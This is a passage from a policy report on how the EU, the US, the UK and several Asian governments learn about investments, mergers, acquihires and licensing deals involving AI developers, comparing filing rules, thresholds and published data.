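- any arrangements for joint research, licensing of intellectual property or movement of key staff;
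- the date of completion, actual or planned;
- other deals the parties had made or announced;
- public money the investor had received for work in these technologies.

The European question about research, licenses and staff is the best one on the list. The American form doesn't require investors to say whether engineers moved as part of the deal, so a state with good answers to the European question would know more about what the foreign company could do next.

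After collecting the data, each state was to assess the deals one by one. The Commission wanted officials to consider how mature the technology was, whether the destination country already had it, and whether that country had a history of acquiring technology in worrying ways. States were to follow a common method, but the Commission and the expert group had not yet developed it. Governments therefore had to start designing their data collection before agreeing how to assess the data, which makes it more likely that the 27 states' results won't be comparable.

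### Asking without compelling

Because a European Commission recommendation does not bind member states, each government could decide whether to take part and whether to require companies to answer or only ask them. The Commission suggested adapting existing mechanisms. The Danish government's *Grund- og nærhedsnotat til Folketingets Europaudvalg*, a memo to the Danish parliament's Europe committee, describes a review carried out in cooperation with companies, followed by a risk assessment.

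Cooperation takes few resources and may work well in a small country with a few dozen relevant firms that officials know by name. It works worst for the deals of most concern, whose investors can decline to answer. Cross-border funds are another weak spot. If a fund has its legal home in Luxembourg, its managers in Paris and most of its money from Germany, three governments could each record its investments, or each assume that another one would. The Commission asked states to share information on individual deals through the expert group, which might catch duplicates but would help less with a deal that all three governments had missed.

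The European Commission asked governments to name a contact point by March 15, 2025, send a progress update by July 15, 2025, and submit a full report by June 30, 2026. It described the exercise as time-limited, so the European review could produce only one set of data, while the United States continues to receive notices.

### What came back

Member states sent in their interim reports in July 2025, according to Dechert. As of early December 2026, neither those reports nor the full ones due in June 2026 appear to be public. There also seems to be no public count of the participating states, the deals they found or the AI developers involved. The gaps that states ran into are not public either, though they might have been the most useful lesson for other governments.

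This is only weak evidence that the review failed, because the Commission had asked states to report to it and to one another, not to the public, and to classify the data where necessary. But outsiders can't judge the review's coverage or precision, and companies that answered can't see what purpose their answers served.

The EU could publish more about outbound investment without exposing any company's business. It already issues a yearly report on investment coming into Europe. The European Commission's *Fifth Annual Report on the screening of foreign direct investments* (2025) gives trends and figures drawn partly from the reports of all 27 member states, but describes transparency on individual deals as "neither possible nor appropriate". The same approach would work for outbound deals.

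The European Commission's policy paper *Strengthening EU economic security* (2025), issued almost five months after the interim reports were due, is the best available clue to what the Commission thought of them. It lists outbound monitoring among existing security tools and announces no new outbound measure. Many of its new plans are about information, including an Economic Security Information Hub to pool what EU and national bodies know, a secure system for exchanging classified information on subjects including "transactions of potential concern", and regular calls for evidence from industry. The Commission also planned to explore a pilot scheme to identify start-ups in critical technologies that hostile foreign buyers might target.

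The interim reports may have shown too little risk to justify a new law, or they may have contained too little data to show anything. The plans fit the second explanation slightly better, since a government satisfied with its information would be unlikely to put so much effort into gathering more. But most of the plans concern supply chains and money entering Europe, so they may be unrelated to the outbound review.

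The next step was still unclear in 2026. Dechert reported that no details of a possible EU outbound screening system were public, and thought such a system might list sensitive activities and leave the scope to member states. Germany had not decided how it would implement any future controls. When the EU adopted its new inbound screening law in June, the Commission promised a further initiative, but on conditions for inbound investment, according to a statement in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026). The US government may press for further steps, and Rhodium Group expects it to rely on the economic-security clauses in its trade deals.

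### Taiwan's approvals

Taiwan has decades of the kind of records the Commission was trying to assemble. Its law on relations with mainland China requires residents and companies to get the economics ministry's permission before investing or cooperating on technology there, though small investments need only a declaration. The ministry approved more than 40,000 investments worth roughly $200 billion between 1991 and 2021, and it publishes monthly totals.

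Those totals show broad shifts well. Mainland China's share of Taiwan's approved outbound investment fell from more than 80 percent in 2010 to about 11 percent in 2023. The evidence that approvals give early warning of a particular technology is weaker. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, applied in December 2015 to build a $3 billion plant in Nanjing, and the ministry approved it about two months later. Officials had more than two years' notice before the plant began volume production in 2018, but TSMC had announced the application publicly, so everyone else had the same notice.

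A company may not ask for approval even when it is required to. In July 2022 the electronics manufacturer Foxconn disclosed a stake of about $800 million in Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese chip group, without getting permission. Foxconn agreed to sell the stake that December, and the ministry fined it NT$10 million, about $330,000. The fine was about 0.04 percent of the investment, small enough that a large company could treat it as a fee. By comparison, Amidi's fine was more than twice its investment.

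### South Korea and Japan

South Korea collects reports on outbound direct investment in every country and industry. Residents normally report before they invest, usually to a bank, and the state-owned Export-Import Bank of Korea publishes statistics from the reports. The reports show officials where the money went but little about the know-how that went with it. A separate law covers exports of "national core technology", which includes some advanced chip processes. The technology's owner needs approval to export it if the state helped pay for the research, and otherwise has to report the export beforehand.

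Japan also collects reports on direct investment abroad under its foreign-exchange law, mostly after the investment is made. It requires advance notice for only a few industries, such as fishing, leather and weapons, which reflect concerns much older than AI. Both countries use their investment reports mainly to produce economic statistics.

### China's own filings

Chinese companies that invest abroad generally have to register with the authorities, and need approval to invest in sensitive countries or industries. For AI, a more important filing is the one founders make when they put a Chinese start-up under an offshore holding company to raise foreign money. China's foreign-exchange rules require them to register that holding company. This structure has long been common among start-ups that take American venture capital. Chinese officials could therefore learn that a start-up was preparing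 to raise money abroad before any American investor had a deal to report to the Treasury.

China also requires licenses for exports of listed technologies, and in 2020 it added some AI technologies, including personalized recommendation, to the list. A Chinese developer that sells such technology to a foreign buyer must disclose the deal to get a license. The authorities publish totals for outbound investment but not the individual filings. Rhodium Group describes Beijing as building its own outbound restrictions in parallel with Washington's.

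| System | What it covers | Must firms file? | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU review, 2025–26 | Chips, quantum technology and mainly the largest generative AI, in any country outside the EU | Each state decides | No totals so far |
| US program (OISP) | Chips, quantum technology and some AI, in China | Yes, after closing | One total, about 100 notices |
| Taiwan | All investment and technology cooperation in mainland China | Yes, mostly for approval | Monthly totals |
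| South Korea | Direct investment in any country; exports of core technology | Yes, normally beforehand | Investment totals by country and industry |
| Japan | Direct investment in any country | Yes, mostly afterward | Investment totals by country and industry |
| China | Investment abroad, founders' offshore holding companies, exports of listed technology | Yes, with approval for some | Totals for outbound investment |

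The governments that publish the most data sort deals by ordinary industry categories, which generally put an AI laboratory in the same group as a maker of accounting software. The American and European programs define AI much more precisely but publish almost nothing about what they find. Outside researchers therefore can't identify a rising AI developer from the published figures, although officials who can read the individual filings might be able to.

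## Which AI deals appear in merger filings, and which do not?

The American merger-notification system is almost fifty years old and receives far more filings than the Treasury's outbound investment program (OISP). Companies reported 2,006 transactions in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 through September 2025), according to FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. At that rate, the two antitrust agencies hear of as many deals in three weeks as the Treasury did in the first 21 months of the OISP. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, puts the preliminary total for fiscal 2026 at 2,555. The preliminary 2025 total later fell by 4.5 percent, so the final 2026 figure will probably be nearer 2,440.

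Nobody outside the agencies knows how many of those deals involved AI, because the filings are confidential and the annual report sorts deals by price and by the companies' assets and sales, not by industry. But the law sets out which deals need a filing, and several of the best-known recent AI deals went ahead without one.

### How a filing works

Congress wanted officials to hear of mergers before they closed because courts were reluctant to break up a finished deal. A deal above the 2026 minimum of $133.9 million may need a filing, and one above $535.5 million generally does, whatever the size of the companies, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*.

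For deals between those two figures, the filing requirement also depends on the size of the companies. Usually one side must have at least $267.8 million in sales or assets and the other at least $26.8 million. A target that manufactures nothing, such as a software developer, meets the lower test only if it has at least $26.8 million in assets or $267.8 million in sales. So a technology giant could buy a lab with 20 researchers, no revenue and $15 million in the bank for $400 million and not have to file.

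Both sides normally file, and the buyer pays a fee that rises with the price of the deal. Skadden's *FTC Announces 2026 HSR Notification Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026) lists fees from $35,000 to $2.46 million. On the current form, each side identifies its owners and subsidiaries, sorts its US revenue by standard industry code and attaches the agreement. It also attaches certain documents written for its officers or directors, mainly those that discuss the deal in terms of competitors, market shares or sales growth.

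Those documents are probably the most useful part of the filing for learning about AI, because a board paper explaining why a company wants a laboratory will usually describe what the laboratory can do. The industry codes, like the categories in Asian investment statistics, are little use for identifying AI developers, and a laboratory without sales has no revenue to classify.

The usual 30-day wait falls to 15 days for a cash tender offer or a purchase out of bankruptcy. During the wait, the FTC and the Justice Department agree which of them will examine a deal that looks worrying, a step called clearance. If that agency still has questions near the end of the wait, it issues a *second request*, a demand for more documents that extends the wait.

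Few deals get that far. Leaving out those in which a second request was legally impossible, companies reported 1,944 transactions in fiscal 2025. One agency or the other got clearance to investigate 189 of them (9.7 percent) and issued second requests in 41 (2.1 percent). For the rest, A&O Shearman's *Filing volumes stabilize and consent decrees return* notes, the waiting period ran out without even a preliminary investigation. The share that officials examined depended heavily on the price:

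| Price of the deal | Deals reported | Initial investigation | Second request |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150–200 million | 286 | 4.5% | 1.4% |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 548 | 7.8% | 2.2% |
| $1–10 billion | 599 | 14.2% | 2.7% |
| Over $10 billion | 19 | 52.6% | 21.1% |

Antitrust officials look for harm to competition, and a start-up with few customers seldom has enough market share to worry them. The purchase of a small AI company is therefore unlikely to get much attention even when the parties file, though it might be of great interest to someone tracking AI capability.

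The only information outsiders get from the filings is the names of the companies, which the FTC posts on its website when officials agree to end the waiting period early. In fiscal 2025 companies requested early termination in 911 transactions and got it in 265, so about one in eight of all reported deals became public this way. From fiscal 2022 through 2024 the agencies granted only eight such requests in total.

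### The form that lasted a year

On February 10, 2025, the FTC replaced its HSR form with a much longer one that all five commissioners had voted for. Katten's *FTC Reverts to Prior HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denies Stay* describes the main additions as written explanations and a wider set of documents. Three of the new questions would have been useful for following AI.

- **Overlaps.** Each side had to describe any product that competed with the other side's, including products that it was still planning. An AI laboratory often has more plans than products.
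- **Supply links.** Each side had to describe significant sales to the other, or to the other's competitors, and identify the largest customers involved.
- **Foreign subsidies.** Each side had to disclose certain subsidies from governments or organizations that US law treats as a concern, such as those of China and Russia. Congress had ordered this question in 2022.

The supply question was the most promising. Suppose a cloud company wanted to buy an AI laboratory that rented chips from it. On the old form, the cloud company would report the rent only as part of its data-processing revenue. On the new one, it would have had to describe how much computing it sold to the laboratory and to the laboratory's rivals, and name its biggest customers among those rivals. Officials would have learned something about several AI developers from a deal that involved only one, but only when somebody proposed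 a merger, and only about the companies in that market.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, challenged the new form in a Texas federal court in January 2025, and Judge Jeremy Kernodle struck it down on February 12, 2026. The HSR Act allows the FTC to require information that is "necessary and appropriate" for deciding whether a deal breaks antitrust law. According to National Law Review's *District Court Vacates Rule Substantially Revising HSR Premerger Notification Form* (2026), Kernodle found that the FTC had not shown the new questions met that test, although by the agency's own account they more than tripled the time and expense of filing. He also faulted the FTC for not explaining why cheaper methods, such as voluntary submissions or more focused second requests, would not work. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, welcomed the ruling, arguing that more than 98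 percent of reported deals pose no plausible threat to competition.

The FTC argued that Judge Kernodle had in effect asked it to identify a harmful merger that the longer form would have stopped, according to WilmerHale's *A Very Merry [Un]birthday to the New HSR Form* (2026). The complaint has some merit, because an agency that overlooks a deal for lack of information will struggle to prove that it did. But the FTC was asking thousands of companies to bear a definite cost for a benefit it could only estimate, and the judge's alternatives were reasonable.

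For AI, the legal test matters more than the outcome. The FTC has to justify each question by its value for antitrust, so it probably couldn't ask about training compute or model capabilities just because another part of the government wanted to know. Congress could require such questions, as it did for foreign subsidies, though even the subsidy question is gone for now because Kernodle threw out the whole form.

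Neither the judge nor the appeals court would suspend the ruling, so in March 2026 the agencies returned to the earlier form, though they still accept the longer one from filers who choose to use it. On May 26 the appeals court paused the FTC's appeal at the agency's request, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *HSR Update*. MLex's *Court stays proceedings in US FTC appeal of US Chamber win* (2026) reports that the pause lasts until December 31. The FTC wants to publish any new proposal by then, but none seems to have appeared by early December. Even a prompt proposal would need a comment period and further steps (DLA Piper, 2026), and A&O Shearman's *The HSR Rollercoaster* suggests the old form could last until 2028.

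Staff reviewed more than 3,000 filings while the longer form was in force, according to FTC and DOJ's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026). An official could start with those to learn whether detailed merger filings reveal anything about AI. But neither form covers deals that need no filing.

### Large investments without a filing

The HSR Act covers purchases of voting shares, of assets, and of controlling stakes in businesses that are not corporations. AI developers have raised much of their money in ways that avoid all three.

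The simplest way for a laboratory to raise a large sum without a merger filing is to have many investors. Each investor counts only its own holding, so a laboratory can raise $1 billion from ten unrelated funds, at $100 million each, without any filing. An investor that buys no more than 10 percent of the voting shares and does not intend to influence the business is exempt, however much it pays.

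Investors can also buy convertible securities, which carry no vote yet but can later be exchanged for shares. These purchases generally need no filing, as Sullivan & Cromwell explain. The agencies complain that by the time the investor converts and they review the deal, it is already finished. Amazon invested $8 billion in the AI developer Anthropic through convertible notes and exchanged some of them for nonvoting stock. An investor that never acquires voting shares may never have to file.

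The rules for partnerships and limited liability companies are looser still. Only a buyer that gains control has to file, and control generally means a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the business closes. From 2019, Microsoft invested in an arm of OpenAI organized this way, and maintained that it did not control OpenAI.

The investments by Amazon and Microsoft were also *cloud partnerships*, in which a company that rents out computing power invests in an AI developer and the developer agrees to buy computing from it. These deals are among the most informative about AI capability because they combine funding with access to chips, but a rule about voting shares covers neither the investment nor the computing agreement.

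In June 2025 Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models, according to Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal, three Democratic senators who asked the agencies to examine such deals. They said Meta also hired Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new laboratory. The stake fell just short of majority control, and news reports at the time described it as nonvoting.

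Foreign developers are mostly outside the system too. Buying shares in a foreign company is exempt unless that company has substantial sales or assets in the United States, so an American firm could normally buy a laboratory in Paris or Seoul that had no American business without telling the FTC. Merger filings are therefore a poor guide to how AI capability spreads between countries, and at best show how it moves among firms already active in the American market.

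### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A company can also get most of what it wants from an AI developer without buying any of it. It hires the founders and the best engineers, pays to license the technology, and leaves the original company in existence with a smaller staff. Lawyers call this a "reverse acquihire". It needs no filing under the usual reading of the HSR rules, because employees are not assets, and neither is a license that leaves the owner free to license others. An exclusive license can count as a purchase of assets, so a deal that includes one may need a filing.

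Microsoft made the first well-known deal of this kind in March 2024. It hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the chatbot developer Inflection, along with most of its roughly 70 employees, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a license. That June, Amazon hired David Luan, the chief executive of Adept, and about two thirds of its staff. Adept was building AI agents to operate ordinary software. In August, Google licensed the technology of the chatbot company Character.AI for a reported $2.7 billion and hired its founders, the former Google researchers Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, along with about 30 colleagues.

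Nvidia's deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, was several times larger. On December 24, 2025, the companies announced that Nvidia would take a non-exclusive license and hire many of Groq's key people, including its founder, Jonathan Ross. Warren and Blumenthal (2026), two of the senators who had written about Scale AI, put the price at $20 billion. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion.

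| Deal | Announced | Reported price | US merger filing | US inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | None, by all accounts | FTC, reported in June 2024 |
| Amazon and Adept | June 2024 | About $330 million | None known | FTC, reported in July 2024 |
| Google and Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | None known | Justice Department, reported in May 2025 |
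| Nvidia and Groq | December 2025 | $17–20 billion | None | Justice Department, opened soon after the announcement |

The column on filings needs care because filings are secret, and outsiders can seldom prove that one does not exist. For Groq, Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq* states that the companies did not submit the deal for review. For Inflection and Character.AI, the press reported that officials were asking whether the buyers had arranged the deals to escape review, which they would have had little reason to ask if the buyers had filed. For Adept, the only evidence is that no filing has been reported.

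Officials learned of the four deals because the companies announced all of them. According to the annual report, the agencies also look for unreported mergers in the news and trade publications and take tips from competitors, customers and suppliers. These methods work well when a famous founder changes companies, but they would work less well if a company quietly hired twelve engineers from a little-known laboratory.

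FTC rules require officials to disregard any device that companies use to avoid filing and to look at the substance of the deal. The Justice Department appears to be relying on this rule in its Groq investigation, and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. The department could impose a fine but is unlikely to try to undo the deal, according to a New York Times report summarized by Reuters.

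A fine might be small compared with the price of the deal. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 per day of violation. Counted from the announcement to early December 2026, the total would be about $18 million, or roughly 0.1 percent of the lower price. Penalties are larger when an investor breaks the rules many times. Robinson reports that the Justice Department accused the investment firm KKR of altering or withholding documents in its filings and sometimes not filing at all, and that the case now awaits a court's decision on a proposed penalty of $250 million.

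If all four buyers had filed, officials would have heard of each deal at least 30 days before it closed and could have read what Microsoft's or Nvidia's directors thought they were getting. That would have been valuable for antitrust but added little early warning of capability, since Inflection, Adept, Character.AI and Groq had all raised large sums publicly and released products or research. Officials would also have learned where the talent was going next about a month before the press did.

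### What companies disclosed under orders

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the FTC order companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of anything. The FTC has used this power twice to study deals that do not appear in merger filings.

In February 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to report the acquisitions they had made from 2010 through 2019 without an HSR filing. The results, which it published in September 2021, covered 616 transactions worth more than $1 million each, excluding patent purchases and cases where a company only hired a team. About 65 percent cost between $1 million and $25 million. Of the targets whose age was known, about 39 percent were less than five years old. In more than three quarters of the deals, founders and key employees agreed not to compete with the buyer, and in 79 percent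 the buyer promised them deferred or conditional pay.

Those contract terms suggest that the buyers often wanted the people at least as much as the products. The study also shows that lowering the price threshold would have a limited effect. Ninety-four of the deals were already above the threshold at the time and went unreported for other reasons, such as exemptions or the size of the companies. A threshold of $25 million would have missed most of the others.

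The five largest technology companies made 616 deals over ten years, or about five a month, which is roughly the rate at which the Treasury receives outbound investment notices. If the FTC had asked to be notified of every deal, one official could have read the notices. Instead, it learned of the deals through a study, when the oldest were more than a decade old.

The second study concerned cloud partnerships. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. A year later its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Staff found that the cloud companies, which had invested more than $20 billion in total, had received large equity stakes or rights to share revenue, along with some consultation rights, control and exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the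 money on their investors' cloud services. The partners also shared computing resources, intellectual property, and confidential technical and financial information.

FTC staff thought the arrangements could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it costly for the two AI developers to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies information that rivals could not obtain. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the agency's chairman, supported publishing the facts but objected to the staff's discussion of possible harm.

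The FTC's orders produced more detail than any merger form would have, because they went to both sides and let staff read the contracts, including the terms on chips. But the FTC first had to know whom to ask. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, four and a half years before the orders went out, and by 2024 OpenAI was the most famous AI company in the world. Compulsory studies explain important relationships very well but are bad at finding them early.

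### The European approaches

The European Union has tried something close to the standing duty that the 2021 study implies. Article 14 of its Digital Markets Act applies to "gatekeepers", companies the European Commission has designated as controlling the most important digital platforms, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. A gatekeeper must notify the Commission before completing any acquisition in the digital sector, however small. It must report the deal's value, the companies' turnover and fields of activity, and the reasons for the purchase. The Commission passes this information to national authorities, which can ask it to review a deal in some circumstances.

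The Commission has to publish a list of these acquisitions every year, and reporters have used it to find small purchases that Apple had not announced. This is an advantage over the American system, where a small purchase may leave no official record. It is harder to tell how many of the deals involve AI, because there seems to be no official count by technology, and the buyer of a three-person software company may not describe the company's work as AI.

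Article 14 also has two large gaps. It covers only a *concentration*, the EU's term for a lasting change in who controls a business, so it does not cover a cloud partnership without control. It also applies only when the buyer is a designated gatekeeper. Nvidia, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is not one, so its purchase of a European start-up would not trigger the article.

Team-hiring deals may appear in merger filings. In September 2024 the European Commission concluded that Microsoft's agreements with Inflection amounted to a concentration, because Microsoft had in effect taken over Inflection's position in the market. By that reasoning, a gatekeeper that made a similar deal today should report it. The Commission could not review the Inflection deal itself because it fell below the EU's turnover thresholds. Seven member states had asked the Commission to step in, but they withdrew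 their requests after the EU's highest court ruled that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also treated the hiring as a merger, and cleared it.

Most European merger laws base notification requirements on turnover, which a young AI company may not have. Since 2017 Germany has also required notice of some deals worth more than €400 million when the target has little turnover but substantial operations in Germany. Austria has a similar rule starting at €200 million.

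That condition about local operations decided both big AI cases. In 2023 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, found that Microsoft had gained important influence over OpenAI through its 2019 investment, but that the deal did not have to be notified because OpenAI had no substantial operations in Germany at the time. A year later it reached a similar conclusion about Inflection. It accepted that taking over a company's staff can be a merger and that the price was high enough, but found that Inflection had done too little business in Germany.

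A country has good reason not to demand filings about companies with no connection to it. But requiring a local connection excludes the deals that would give the earliest warning, because a laboratory generally hires researchers and trains models before it has customers abroad. OpenAI, for example, was already well known by the time it had millions of German users, so a merger filing at that point would have come too late to give early warning.

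### Bringing team hires into the American rules

In their March 2026 request for comments, the agencies described an "uptick" in unreported deals that in practice remove a competitor, and asked whether the form and rules should change to cover acquihires, reverse acquihires, some non-exclusive licenses and convertible securities. *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the day after the request came out, the FTC's top antitrust official said reverse acquihires appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting. State attorneys general also asked for more disclosure of acquihires, according to Haynes Boone's *HSR Update*. As of early December 2026, the federal rules have not changed.

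In the same request, the agencies suggested asking about sovereign wealth funds and whether the parties have complied with CFIUS rules. Those answers would make merger filings slightly more like the security notices, although the law restricts who the antitrust agencies may show the answers to.

Most of the objections concern breadth. Davis Polk's *Antitrust agencies request public comment* warns of a flood of filings about ordinary business deals. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, wants the agencies to show first which problems their existing powers cannot solve. That demand is fair in antitrust, because the agencies can already challenge deals that companies never had to report, as the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in Hart-Scott-Rodino Merger Review* describes. The demand is weaker as an argument about information, because officials can't challenge a deal they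 don't know about.

The start-up advocacy group Engine argues in *The FTC and DOJ want to rewrite merger filing rules* that strict merger review helps cause license-and-hire deals. Founders want a way to sell, so if ordinary acquisitions become slower and riskier, they will choose whatever kind of deal remains open. This is plausible, and it means that a rule covering today's license-and-hire deals would push some companies toward another kind of deal.

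It might still be worth trying a narrow rule that requires a company to file when it pays another firm far more than the HSR minimum and hires that firm's chief executive within, say, six months. This rule would have covered all four deals above and Meta's deal with Scale AI. Few ordinary license agreements would meet both conditions. A buyer could avoid filing by hiring the chief scientist instead or by waiting seven months, but founders who are leaving for a rival seldom want to wait that long.

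## What do inbound investment screens with an AI category record?

American merger officials publish no count of the filings that concern AI, but the British government has published one. Its National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, requires a buyer to notify the government before taking control of a company that does certain work in any of 17 sensitive fields, including AI. Officials in the Investment Security Unit, part of the Cabinet Office, read the notices, and a minister decides the difficult cases.

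A British notice is a request for permission. The buyer may not close until the government approves, and the government can block the deal without going to court.

### When a buyer has to file

A buyer must file when its shares or votes in the company rise above 25 percent, rise above 50 percent or reach 75 percent, or when it gains enough votes to pass or block company resolutions. A fund that buys 20 percent of a robotics firm does not have to file, but it must if it later buys another 10 percent. It normally would not have to file again to go from 30 to 45 percent.

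The UK's National Security and Investment Act applies to buyers of any nationality, including British ones. In the year to March 2025, 65 percent of accepted notices involved a British-linked buyer and 29 percent an American-linked one, according to the UK Government's annual report, *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2025). These groups overlap because a deal can have several buyers. One reason for the high British share is that moving a subsidiary between two holding companies in the same group could also require a notice.

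Officials took a median of seven working days to accept a mandatory notice, and then had 30 working days to clear the deal or "call it in" for a full review. They may call in a deal only if they reasonably suspect a risk to national security. The full review lasts up to 30 working days, and the government can add 45 more. It ends in either a clearance or a *final order*, which sets conditions, blocks the deal or makes the buyer undo it. Officials issued final orders a median of 136 calendar days after receiving the notice.

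If a buyer closes without approval, the deal is legally void, so the buyer does not own the shares it paid for. The government can also fine the buyer up to £10 million or 5 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to prison. But in the year to March 2025, the government identified 60 cases of closing without approval and fined nobody, though it made the companies show that they had taken steps to prevent a repeat.

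The voiding rule probably matters more than the fines. Buyers can ask the government to validate a void deal afterward, and 55 applied that year. A company with doubtful ownership is hard to sell or borrow against, so a missing notice is likely to come out when the next buyer's lawyers check its history. An American investor who skips an OISP notice still owns the shares, and so has less reason to report the omission later.

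### What the law means by AI

The regulations that define the 17 fields, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), describe AI as technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret the data in a way meant to approximate human thinking, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions. A company falls under the rule if it does AI research, or develops products that use AI, for one of three purposes:

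- identifying or tracking objects, people or events;
- advanced robotics;
- cybersecurity.

The first purpose covers a wide range of ordinary software, including a camera that counts cars in a parking lot, because it identifies objects. Respondents to a government call for evidence suggested narrowing the definition for farming and medical diagnosis, according to the UK Government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024). Officials were also receiving notices about companies that licensed someone else's AI and developed none of their own.

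The same definition can miss a company that trains large language models. If its models write and translate text, and it does no work on tracking, robots or security, its buyer does not have to file. Some respondents named generative AI as a gap. A large laboratory today probably sells some kind of security tool and so falls under the rule anyway, but a young laboratory, the kind an early-warning system is meant to detect, may fall outside it.

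In July 2025 the UK government proposed a new definition in its draft *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025). The draft dropped the three purposes. It covered companies that develop, produce or modify products using an AI system, if that system isn't available to consumers or if the company intends to create a system, change what it can do or make it compute faster. It also covered companies that test AI systems for safety, security, disinformation or dangerous capabilities.

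The government estimated that this would reduce AI notices by one to ten a year, because it would stop getting notices about companies that only license AI. A definition without the three purposes would also bring in companies that had never had to file, so there may be more notices than the government estimated. Several respondents expected that there would be too many.

In March 2026 the government agreed to narrow the draft to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, leaving out licensed third-party AI and routine testing (UK Government, *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations*, 2026). Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but the promised changes do not include one. The minister planned to put the new regulations before Parliament later in 2026, and the 2021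 definition applies until they take effect.

The new definition would be much better for early warning because it is based first on whether a company builds AI. But it would still put a four-person start-up that adjusts a free model in the same category as a company that trains a model from scratch.

### Four years of notices

The figures below come from the Cabinet Office's *Supplementary background information* for the first year and the government's 2025 annual report for the next two. Those for the latest year come from three law firms' accounts of the report published in July 2026: Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Dechert's *Insights from the Latest UK National Security and Investment Act Report* (2026).

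| Year to March | Notices received | Notified deals reviewed | Of those, called in | Called in without a notice | Final orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 866 | 766 | 55 (7.2%) | 10 | 15 |
| 2024 | 906 | 847 | 37 (4.4%) | 4 | 5 |
| 2025 | 1,143 | 1,079 | 49 (4.5%) | 7 | 17 |
| 2026 | 1,324 | 1,220 | 54 (4.4%) | 6 | 9 |

Notices have risen by half in three years, while the share called in has hardly moved since 2024.

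The government's 2024 review of the regulations has the best count for AI. From January 2022 through March 2024, officials reviewed 214 mandatory or late notices that named AI, about 15 percent of all such notices. They called in 11, or 5.1 percent. They also called in four AI deals that the parties had notified voluntarily, and none that officials had found themselves.

For later years, the published rankings of fields limit how many notices could have named AI. AI was not among the three most common fields in the year to March 2025. The third accounted for 19 percent of notices, so no more than about 220 named AI. If AI's share stayed at 15 percent, officials reviewed about 140 mandatory or late AI notices that year and received about 170 the next.

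| Period | AI notices, mandatory or late | AI deals called in | Final orders involving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to March 2024 | 214 | 15, including 4 voluntary | Perhaps 2 |
| Year to March 2025 | About 140 (estimate) | No more than 15 | Between 1 and 5 |
| Year to March 2026 | About 170 (estimate) | No separate estimate | Probably 0 or 1 |

The "perhaps 2" assumes that AI deals received final orders at the same rate as other deals. The government called in 123 deals in that period and issued 20 final orders, or about one for every six, and a sixth of the 11 mandatory or late AI deals is roughly two. In the year to March 2025, final orders touched every sensitive field except synthetic biology and transport, so at least one involved AI. Energy ranked third with five orders, so at most five involved AI. For the latest year, Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026) links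 the nine orders to advanced materials, data infrastructure, military goods and defence, and does not mention AI.

About one AI notice in 20 led to a full review, and between 1 and 4 percent led to an order. These figures may overstate how often AI itself prompted the action, because a deal can belong to several fields, and the government warns that officials may have called in an AI deal because of its defence work.

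AI became more prominent. Mondaq's *Developing trends from the latest annual report on the UK national security* ranks it fifth among fields for deals called in during the year to March 2025. About ten full reviews of AI deals ended in clearance or withdrawal that year, and between 11 and 15 ended in total once final orders are included. Officials had opened only 15 such reviews in the previous 27 months.

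In the narrower hardware categories, officials called in 10.8 percent of notices about computing hardware and 15.2 percent of those about advanced robotics, two or three times the rate for AI.

None of this measures how precisely the screen finds developers that matter. Officials call in a deal because they worry about what the buyer might do, and a trusted buyer could get approval within 30 working days to take over the best AI laboratory in Britain. Chinese-linked buyers accounted for 32 percent of the deals called in during the year to March 2025, but at most 6 percent of the accepted notices. Officials' worries also change with the government. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI, found it uncertain which capabilities the new government would decide Britain must control.

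An official who wants to track AI would learn more by reading the 95 percent of notices that went no further. Each one describes what the company does, and the buyer has to say whether it has filed with screening agencies in other countries in the past year. Outsiders can't read these notices. UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government has to publish a notice of each final order but doesn't have to publish anything about a deal before that. The public record of four years and more than 4,000 notices therefore consists of 46 final orders and some totals.

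### What a British AI developer can do without a notice

A laboratory in Cambridge could raise £300 million from five funds that each take 8 percent, and none of them would have to file. A single investor could also take 24 percent and a board seat without filing. The government may call in such a deal if the investor gains "material influence", but nobody has to report it.

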